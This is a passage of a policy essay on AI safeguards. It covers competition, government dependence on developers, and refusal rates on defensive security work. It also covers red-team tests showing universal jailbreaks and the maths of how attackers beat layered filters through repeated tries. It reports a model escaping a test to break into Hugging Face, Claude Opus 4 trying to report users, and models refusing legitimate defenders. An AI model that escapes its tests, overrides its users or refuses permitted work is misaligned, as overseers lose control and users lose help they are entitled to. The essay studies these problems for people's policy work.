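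Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for its own accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. The developer may still invest too little, because the agencies receive part of the benefit of a safer model without fully paying the developer for it.

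Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the accidents in his model hurt the businesses that use the AI system. A travel agency has a reason to fix a chatbot that embarrasses it, but much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops the same underlying model from helping someone attack a power station. The danger from competition therefore comes largely from losses that fall on outsiders, and a company that had to pay for those losses would gain less by cutting safeguards.

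Moving decisions about safeguards from companies to governments would not remove competitive pressure, because governments compete too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may hesitate to impose measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not doing the same.

### Depending on decisions the government cannot inspect

Just Security's main example of the government's dependence on developers is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The security of US computer systems depended partly on Anthropic's choices, even though the government was openly at odds with the company. Another company with the same model might have sold it to everyone or published its parameters, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but unauthorised users reportedly gained access within weeks.

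Just Security finds that existing laws still leave much to companies' discretion. Under the EU's AI Act, companies largely decide for themselves how far to reduce serious risks, and neither California's law nor New York's lets regulators halt a release. The article therefore recommends that regulators be able to test a model before release and block it if the danger is too great.

Its claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos now looks too strong, given the later order against Fable 5. But even with the power to stop a model, the government still relies heavily on what companies choose to show it when judging the model's safeguards.

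OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a US government testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their models before release. Egan and colleagues thought these arrangements had worked so far, but found uneven participation across the industry and warned that companies could stop cooperating. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. Openness can also hurt a company's image, as when Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

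If companies reveal less, the government has less time to prepare defences, many of them outside the AI industry. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could alter dangerous toxins so that DNA-synthesis companies' screening software would miss them. Microsoft worked with industry and government to repair the software, but some repairs were still incomplete a month later. No chatbot safeguard would have fixed the screening software, and the people who had to fix it could not start until they knew about the problem.

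The September accord promises outside auditors who could reduce this dependence, but the companies choose them, as the Cato Institute notes with approval. Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges in 2023 and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that officials knew even then that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough".

But the government caused some of this dependence itself. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. Egan and colleagues estimate that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation received only $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year, and they recommend $59.2 million. The highest salary in the government's AI evaluation budget was $164,000, while OpenAI was advertising $200,000–370,000 plus shares for similar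 work.

More money would reduce governments' dependence on the companies but not end it. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' capital, staff and knowledge. They want governments to be able to check the companies' work so that governments are not "helplessly dependent", and insist that "companies should not grade their own homework". Yet they recommend starting with voluntary guidance and turning it into technical standards as knowledge improves. Egan and colleagues fear that heavy rules would weaken American companies against foreign competitors, but they want the government to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

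Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to relying on a few executives' judgement, but doubts that a government review would be better if industry helped design it and it could not block a release. She also points out that most researchers who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Without enough of these specialists, even a regulator with the power to reject a company's safeguards would have to trust much of what the company told it.

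## The case that guardrails burden defenders more than attackers

Many security professionals doubt that stronger safeguards make the public safer, an assumption behind both of the previous views about who should set them. They say filters can't distinguish them from attackers who send the same requests, so honest users lose time to refusals while attackers switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

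Critics of guardrails find their clearest example in a break-in in July 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The model took more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media, and Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse them. This meant showing a model the attacker's real commands and exploit code (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the guardrails of the leading American models blocked this material. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

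The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence that attackers get around them. OpenAI had removed the intruding model's guardrails for the test, so no criminal had to defeat a safeguard or find another model.

### The safety penalty

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, uses that term for the time defenders lose when guardrails meant for the general public block legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells help responding to break-ins and so has a commercial interest in what defenders' tools are allowed to do.

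He accepts that defenders once had good reason to tolerate the restrictions, because the leading models were far better than the alternatives. He thinks open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, so defenders now get little extra capability in return. His remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation using an AI system has the final say over what the system may do. Under this approach, a security team would record how often its model refuses and keep a backup model that will not refuse.

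Hugging Face drew a similar lesson, and added that running a model on its own computers keeps stolen passwords and attack data from leaving the company. But as Bianco points out, Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital's security team probably could not switch as quickly.

### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the problem using 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models refused 12.2% of them. The rate reached 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before anyone exploits them). The models refused no requests to analyse logs. The researchers counted vague answers without usable detail as refusals,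 so some of the requests counted as refused did receive a reply.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The words were only part of the cause. A predictor of refusals given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to attacks, which include much defensive work.

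The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition and 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

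Refusals matter more when the defender is an AI agent, because it may not know to rephrase a request or ask a colleague. If each step had an independent 12.2% chance of being refused, an agent would complete ten steps without a refusal only about 27% of the time.

The models in the study date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The researchers also had no requests from attackers to test, so they could not say how much harm the same caution prevented. Evidence about newer models is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said it refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. SC Media also cites the security researcher Matt Suiche, who found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic had described the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

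### Judging the task instead of the stated purpose

Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at working out a user's intent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) disagree with this aim, since anyone can lie about their purpose. They gave three leading models two requests for exactly the same actions, with different introductions. All three models refused one and carried out the other.

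The paper, which comes mostly from the security company Irregular and had some funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes rating the technical content of a request on five dimensions. Two requests that look almost identical show how they work. One user wants a script to run whenever someone logs in to a Windows computer. The other wants software to load whenever a particular Cisco network device starts. Established lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the five ratings separate them:

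| Dimension | What it measures | Windows computer | Cisco device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | One to three years' experience | More than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
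| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

A company then decides which combinations to allow. The paper's strictest sample policy uses only two of the dimensions, and permits a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Looser policies use all five. A company could, for instance, let a model scan code for flaws, make it more cautious when the user also wants a working exploit, and have it refuse when the user wants it to find and attack targets.

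Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed. A live service would need software to rate them. Rating requests one at a time also misses an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. The method makes decisions more consistent, but it does not remove the dual-use problem, because a hired tester and a thief who ask for the same exploit get the same five ratings.

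### Why most blocks are mistakes

The earlier example of a million security requests assumed a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, but even a far more accurate classifier would mostly block honest people if attackers were rare enough. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

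In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then:

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

Catching more attackers barely changes the result. If the classifier caught all 100, about 98% of its blocks would still be mistakes. The company would have to cut the classifier's false-positive rate about fiftyfold, to one harmless request in 100,000, for half of the blocks to be correct.

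These mistakes also affect some users more than others. The 5,000 blocked requests are one in every 2,000 harmless ones, a rate most users would never notice. But if security professionals send 50,000 of the day's requests and all the mistakes fall on them, one in ten of their requests is blocked.

The classifier may still be worth having, because a missed attack can cost far more than a mistaken block. If each mistaken block wastes $20 of someone's time, the total is $100,000 a day. The classifier is then worth having if the malicious requests it stops would have caused, on average, more than about $1,000 of damage each. If one malicious request in 1,000 would lead to a $10 million attack, the average is at least $10,000, well above that threshold.

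Critics can make the classifier harder to justify with two plausible assumptions. Suppose one of the 5,000 mistaken blocks delays the response to a break-in and adds $1 million to the damage. The average malicious request would then have to cause about $11,000 of damage to justify the classifier. Suppose also that nine in ten blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere. Each block then prevents only a tenth as much harm, so the required damage rises to about $111,000 per request. Safeguards against biological weapons might still meet that threshold, because one successful attack could kill a great many people, but safeguards against routine break-ins might not. The third view is therefore much stronger for ordinary cybersecurity than for biology.

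### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A company can make its model look safe by having it refuse nearly everything, so a fair test has to count both errors. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark from the company where Campbell and his colleagues work, does this by pairing requests. Experienced testers wrote 500 public requests for harmful help, and each has a harmless partner on a similar topic, such as the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Three AI judges answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each reply to a harmful request, and the risk score is the average percentage of yes answers. Another model counts how many harmless requests the tested model refuses. Lower is better on both scores:

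| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.02 | 2.87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious model on both measures and DeepSeek R1 the least, which suggests a trade-off between the two errors. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than Claude Opus 4 on both, so a developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other.

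All six models are from 2025 or earlier. Scale AI has since added models from 2026, including Meta's Muse Spark, with a risk score of 20.22, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 20.52. The lowest score on the newer list is 8.24. The list gives only risk scores, so it doesn't show whether current models refuse too much. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) applies the paired design to 1,235 tasks in Korean and English to separate the effects of language and national setting.

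A good score on *Fortress* gives security professionals only limited reassurance. *Fortress* covers weapons, political violence and crime, but has no separate section on hacking. Its harmful and harmless requests also differ in wording, so a model could separate every pair and still be unable to tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same request.

### Narrower rules

Companies can reduce mistaken blocks by making their rules more precise, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The block also stopped legitimate work that only looks dangerous. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

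To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

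Anthropic says the change cut biology requests passed from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the 85% more narrowly, to blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Neither post gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the change reduced safety. In the worked example, an 85% cut would leave 750 mistaken blocks a day, and 88% of all blocks would still be mistakes.

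Patients, students and doctors gained most from the new rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension, it said a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 partly reversed this in September, and Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. The drop came partly from better sorting of requests and partly from a decision to accept more risk by letting users search source code for flaws. Anthropic still redirected requests for exploits and break-in tests to weaker models, and it expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than those on its less capable Opus 5.

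### Access for people the company trusts

Companies also vet users, because they can't tell a defender from an attacker by the wording of a request alone. One such scheme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, began with the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

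A larger scheme now takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers in October 2026:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
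| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must first prove its identity and describe its work. If it lacks a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls outbound network traffic and uses strong sign-in. These controls matter because a stolen account would give an attacker the weaker safeguards too.

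Vetting eases the base-rate problem because a developer can loosen its filter for vetted users, among whom attackers are very rare, and keep it tight for everyone else. It works best for organisations that apply before an incident, since one that has just discovered a break-in can't wait two days for approval.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help defenders without giving them the model. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way, and has offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. Such products suit routine repairs better than unusual emergencies,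 in which responders need to ask their own questions.

Independent researchers lose most from vetting. Anthropic lets them apply only for its lowest tier, even though many earn their living by proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's Daybreak programme likewise closes its highest level to individuals, and it requires those at the lower level to have a paid plan. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Cost is therefore the easier barrier to remove, but a subsidy doesn't help researchers who aren't allowed to apply.

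Access has also depended on nationality and profession. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Biologists had to wait longer than security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the biologists' access programme, which the company is developing with the US government, had only just enrolled its first participants.

The developer makes nearly all of these choices. Anthropic consults the US government on every application for Specialized Access, but describes no outside review for the other two tiers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI also decides case by case, and says even a signed contract does not guarantee access.

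Anthropic may have a conflict of interest, because it sells a security scanner that runs on Mythos and also decides which other security companies may build products on the model. Companies that want to offer customers a tool they can prompt freely cannot yet apply.

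## Can safeguards hold against determined attackers?

The three views begin to diverge over the factual question of how well safeguards hold up when skilled people try hard to get past them. If they hold up, developers can voluntarily keep dangerous help from most criminals. If they hold up only at companies that make the effort, critics of company discretion have a reason to want outside checks. If they fail against any determined attacker, they mostly get in the way of honest users, as many security professionals complain. Published tests suggest that no safeguard stops every attack, but that some take attackers far longer to get past than others.

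### Why nobody can prove a model safe

Engineers can sometimes prove that a short program will never do a certain thing. They define that thing mathematically and then reason about every possible input. Neither step works for a language model. No formula separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, because the difference lies in the meaning and often in what the user plans to do with the answer. The possible inputs are also practically endless. If each word in a 20-word sentence has one synonym, the sentence has more than a million versions (2 to the power of 20), even without changes to the word order or the surrounding conversation.

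A developer could easily prove that a model gives no dangerous help if the model refused every request, but nobody would use it. Wherever the developer of a useful model draws the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse, some requests near that line will be wrongly answered or wrongly refused.

Testing can't show that safeguards will hold against determined attackers, because attackers choose their own inputs. If a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from the harmful ones it expects, and its model refuses them all, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests would get through. But that estimate applies only to the kinds of requests it sampled, and an attacker will look for other kinds and needs to find only one request that works.

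Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its defences, notes that researchers described such attacks more than ten years earlier, before today's chatbots existed. Anthropic still knew of no fully robust commercial system built with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work leading the red team that attacks AI systems to test them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies says that models getting better at recognising manipulation has not been the main source of improvement so far, though some people expected this to make the problem fade. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. A more capable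 model can even be easier to attack if the system monitoring it is weaker and can't follow everything the model understands.

### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic's early work on classifiers shows how much a developer could achieve without proof that its safeguards would hold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to build a weapon would need detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, and usually couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is therefore of limited use.

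The researchers began with a constitution, the kind of written rules that Anthropic later revised to narrow Fable 5's biology filter. The one for chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for the various categories. The researchers used software to reword the samples, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent further attacks. They then trained two classifiers on the results, adding ordinary harmless requests so the classifiers would not block too much.

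One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it, since users expect text to appear immediately. After each token (a word or part of a word), this second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on answers already labelled harmful or harmless, and penalised it at every token where its estimate was far from the label. The system can therefore stop a dangerous answer before the worst part appears, though it may also stop a harmless answer that starts in a similar way.

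Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard, offering up to $15,000 for a successful report, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The full prize required one jailbreak that drew answers to all ten, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and nobody found one. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine reached that level of detail on more than six questions. When the standard was raised to about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

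The result is strong, but no company could have sold the prototype, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers later built a more usable version, with a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. But the human attackers had worked on the strict prototype, so their failure is much weaker evidence about the more usable version.

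One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it relied on a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked correctly, but attackers can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' attacks against different combinations of safeguards:

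| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Most of the protection came from the classifiers, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tested. In a separate test with computer-generated attacks, 86% got past refusal training alone, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. The two tests used closely related models but different kinds of attacks. The researchers kept only computer-generated attacks that worked on an unprotected model, whereas many human participants had altered their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave them little useful information.

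In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Participants had advantages that real attackers would lack, since an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But they had only a week, and the top prize of $20,000 was tiny compared with what a government could spend.

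### What government testers found

Anthropic designed and ran these tests of its own product. AISI works with several developers to test their safeguards, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI measures robustness by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a rough measure, but the differences are large enough to survive a good deal of error:

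| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, on other harms and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Of the two systems released six months apart, the later one took AISI's experts about forty times as long to break. They could use an already public attack on the earlier system but had to develop their own for the later one, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. This comparison shows what a developer can achieve in a well-defended field, but it covers only two systems. Basic attacks that anyone could look up still worked on other recent models.

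AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences. A classifier trained to recognise questions about pathogens does not block requests for help with fraud, so a model can be hard to misuse in one field and easy in another. Models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Fields with few legitimate uses are also easier to protect, because the developer can block more without annoying honest users. Cybersecurity is harder to protect than work on dangerous viruses, because programmers look for software flaws every day, while very few people need detailed help with such a virus.

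Supporters of company discretion can fairly say that companies made these gains without a legal requirement, sometimes with AISI's help. Critics can cite the same figures, because they show that the public's protection depends on how much each developer chooses to spend. AISI also doesn't name the developers in its comparisons, so customers and legislators can't tell which models can be jailbroken in minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which does name models, found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four of them.

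### Evidence from 2026

Later tests show the same pattern with stronger models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, reported that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. An earlier model's safeguards against harms other than biology had lasted 10 minutes, so developers may have begun to protect more fields. However, the two tests involved different models and perhaps different standards of success.

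OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the models' risks and how the company tested them, describes the models as a meaningful step up in hacking ability, though short of the company's highest risk level. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. These kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

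AISI found these jailbreaks even though OpenAI was searching too. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing to find universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for about 80 years. The search presumably removed many weaknesses, but its size does not show that few remain.

In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement if it also holds for attacks that OpenAI had not collected.

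Classifiers have also improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack in 1,700 hours of testing drew full answers to all eight test questions. But in February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that automated attacks could beat even the best-defended systems. Davies has said that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, and that "we're a long way from cracking it".

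Developers can't safely count on a jailbreak to make a model less useful to an attacker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the most capable Anthropic model they tested lost an average of 7.7% of its usual score when jailbroken, compared with 33.1% for the smallest. They used harmless biology questions and models from one company, so the loss could be larger in real weapons work.

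### How much extra layers add

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then let only 0.1% through, compared with 10% if they all miss the same ones.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let b be the share of attacks that none of the layers can recognise, and assume that the layers fail independently on the rest. For each layer to miss 10% overall, it must miss (0.1 − b) / (1 − b) of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three is then:

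b + (1 − b) · ((0.1 − b) / (1 − b))³

If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, including 1% that all three miss, about 1.07% of attacks get through. That is more than ten times as many as if the layers failed independently. Improving the layers individually hardly helps if they still share that blind spot. If each missed only 5% of attacks, 1.01% would still get through.

Layers with a common origin are likely to miss the same attacks. Anthropic's prototype, for example, used classifiers built from the same model they protected. A check on who owns the account, or on what the account has asked over several weeks, uses different information from a filter that reads a single message. Such a check should be less likely to miss the attacks that the filter misses, so it may add more protection than another filter, even if it is less accurate on its own.

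Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the three layers above, this gives:

| How the layers fail | Success per try | In 20 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| With a shared blind spot of 1% | 1.07% | 19% | Almost certain |
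| Always together | 10% | 88% | Almost certain |

An attacker facing independent layers will probably succeed if the developer allows 1,000 tries, and will probably fail if the developer closes the account after 20. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so detection and bans can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. If GPT-6 Astra's refusals were its only safeguard, the 8.5% failure rate OpenAI gives would mean an attacker had a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

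Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats nearly the same request will succeed less often than the formula predicts, and one who learns from each refusal will succeed more often. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the successes came late, after five days without any, which is consistent with attackers learning. Because attackers can learn, it is more important to stop them early, before they work out what the filter misses.

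The effect of a ban depends on the price of a new account. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per account needs about 50 accounts on average. If an account costs $5, the attack costs about $250, which would deter almost nobody. If an identity check raises the price of a usable false account to $500, the attack costs about $25,000.

Banning accounts does little to stop attacks spread across many people. When 1,000 people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same 63%, and no single account looks suspicious. If someone who succeeds publishes the jailbreak, others can use it until the developer finds and fixes the weakness.

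Developers can also become stricter with suspicious users without banning them. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In the formula, this lowers p as n rises. But the model could refuse more requests from defenders, whose work often looks like an attack, unless the developer has vetted them in advance.

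### What "robust" can mean

A developer can reasonably claim that its safeguards take a lot of work to beat, that a successful attack unlocks little, and that the company will notice quickly, but it can't honestly promise that the safeguards are impossible to beat.

Whether a jailbreak takes too much work depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert effort will put off a bored teenager and most petty criminals, but a hostile intelligence service could easily spare it. That effort is also needed only to discover a jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has published may take minutes. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks therefore protects the public only if the people who find them keep them private, or the developer fixes the weakness soon after they spread.

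How much an attack unlocks matters especially when the harm takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their best participant, who got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, it would be close to 100%. OpenAI similarly describes its safeguards as barriers placed all along the chain of steps that leads to severe harm.

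The model is deliberately crude, since it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and a real attacker might fill a gap from a textbook or with another company's model. It also suits biology better than hacking. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may fail because of one missing step, whereas a criminal who already knows how to break into networks may need only a single working exploit, which even a narrow jailbreak could provide.

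Quick detection limits the damage from attacks that succeed. Anthropic argues that in normal service, unlike in its demonstration, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers once it found a weakness. The plan is sensible but works only if the attacker triggers the classifiers. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak may get through on the first try. The developer then has to discover the attack another way, such as by reviewing stored conversations or paying outsiders to report what they find.

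Even safeguards that meet all these conditions only delay misuse. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some will protect it poorly. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when misuse becomes cheap and easy. Some people, AISI notes, call this delay an "adaptation buffer". It gives software makers time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare for attacks they know are coming. A safeguard that experts can beat in a day may therefore be worth having if most attackers can't do the same and defenders use the extra months.

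## Do safeguards have to be paid for again with every stronger model?

Delaying misuse works only if developers protect each new model, because the newest models offer help that attackers can't yet get elsewhere. Companies acting voluntarily will be tempted to cut back if protection costs as much again with every release. If most of the work carries over, a company with weak safeguards has less of an excuse. Filters have become much cheaper to run, but for each new model people still have to decide what the filters should block and test whether they block it.

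### What developers pay for

The costs of protection recur for different reasons:

| Cost | What it consists of | What makes it recur |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running filters on requests and answers | Every request |
| Training data | Written rules and labelled examples | New kinds of harm, changes to the rules |
| Red-teaming | People and software searching for jailbreaks | New models, new filters, new attacks |
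| Staff | Researchers and engineers who build and repair safeguards | Launches, newly reported jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Reviewing activity across sessions and accounts | Growth in use |
| Blocked requests | Customers who pay less or leave because the model won't help | Wider safety margins, longer tasks |
| Data retention | Customers who avoid a model because its developer keeps their data | Every model the rule covers |

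Blocked requests and data retention cost a developer sales, and lost sales are harder to measure than the other costs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that a weaker model took over in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. If the share was 5% and those sessions earned half as much as usual, Anthropic would lose 2.5% of its revenue from the model, even if no customer left. Some of the blocks must have looked absurd to users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model.

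At least one very large customer, Microsoft, restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because of the new data retention rule, according to a report by The Verge that Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed the day after the model's launch. Anthropic later worked out an alternative in which customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, pay for the storage and have their own employees review the warnings, which moves part of the cost of monitoring to them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

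### Why earlier work does not fully carry over

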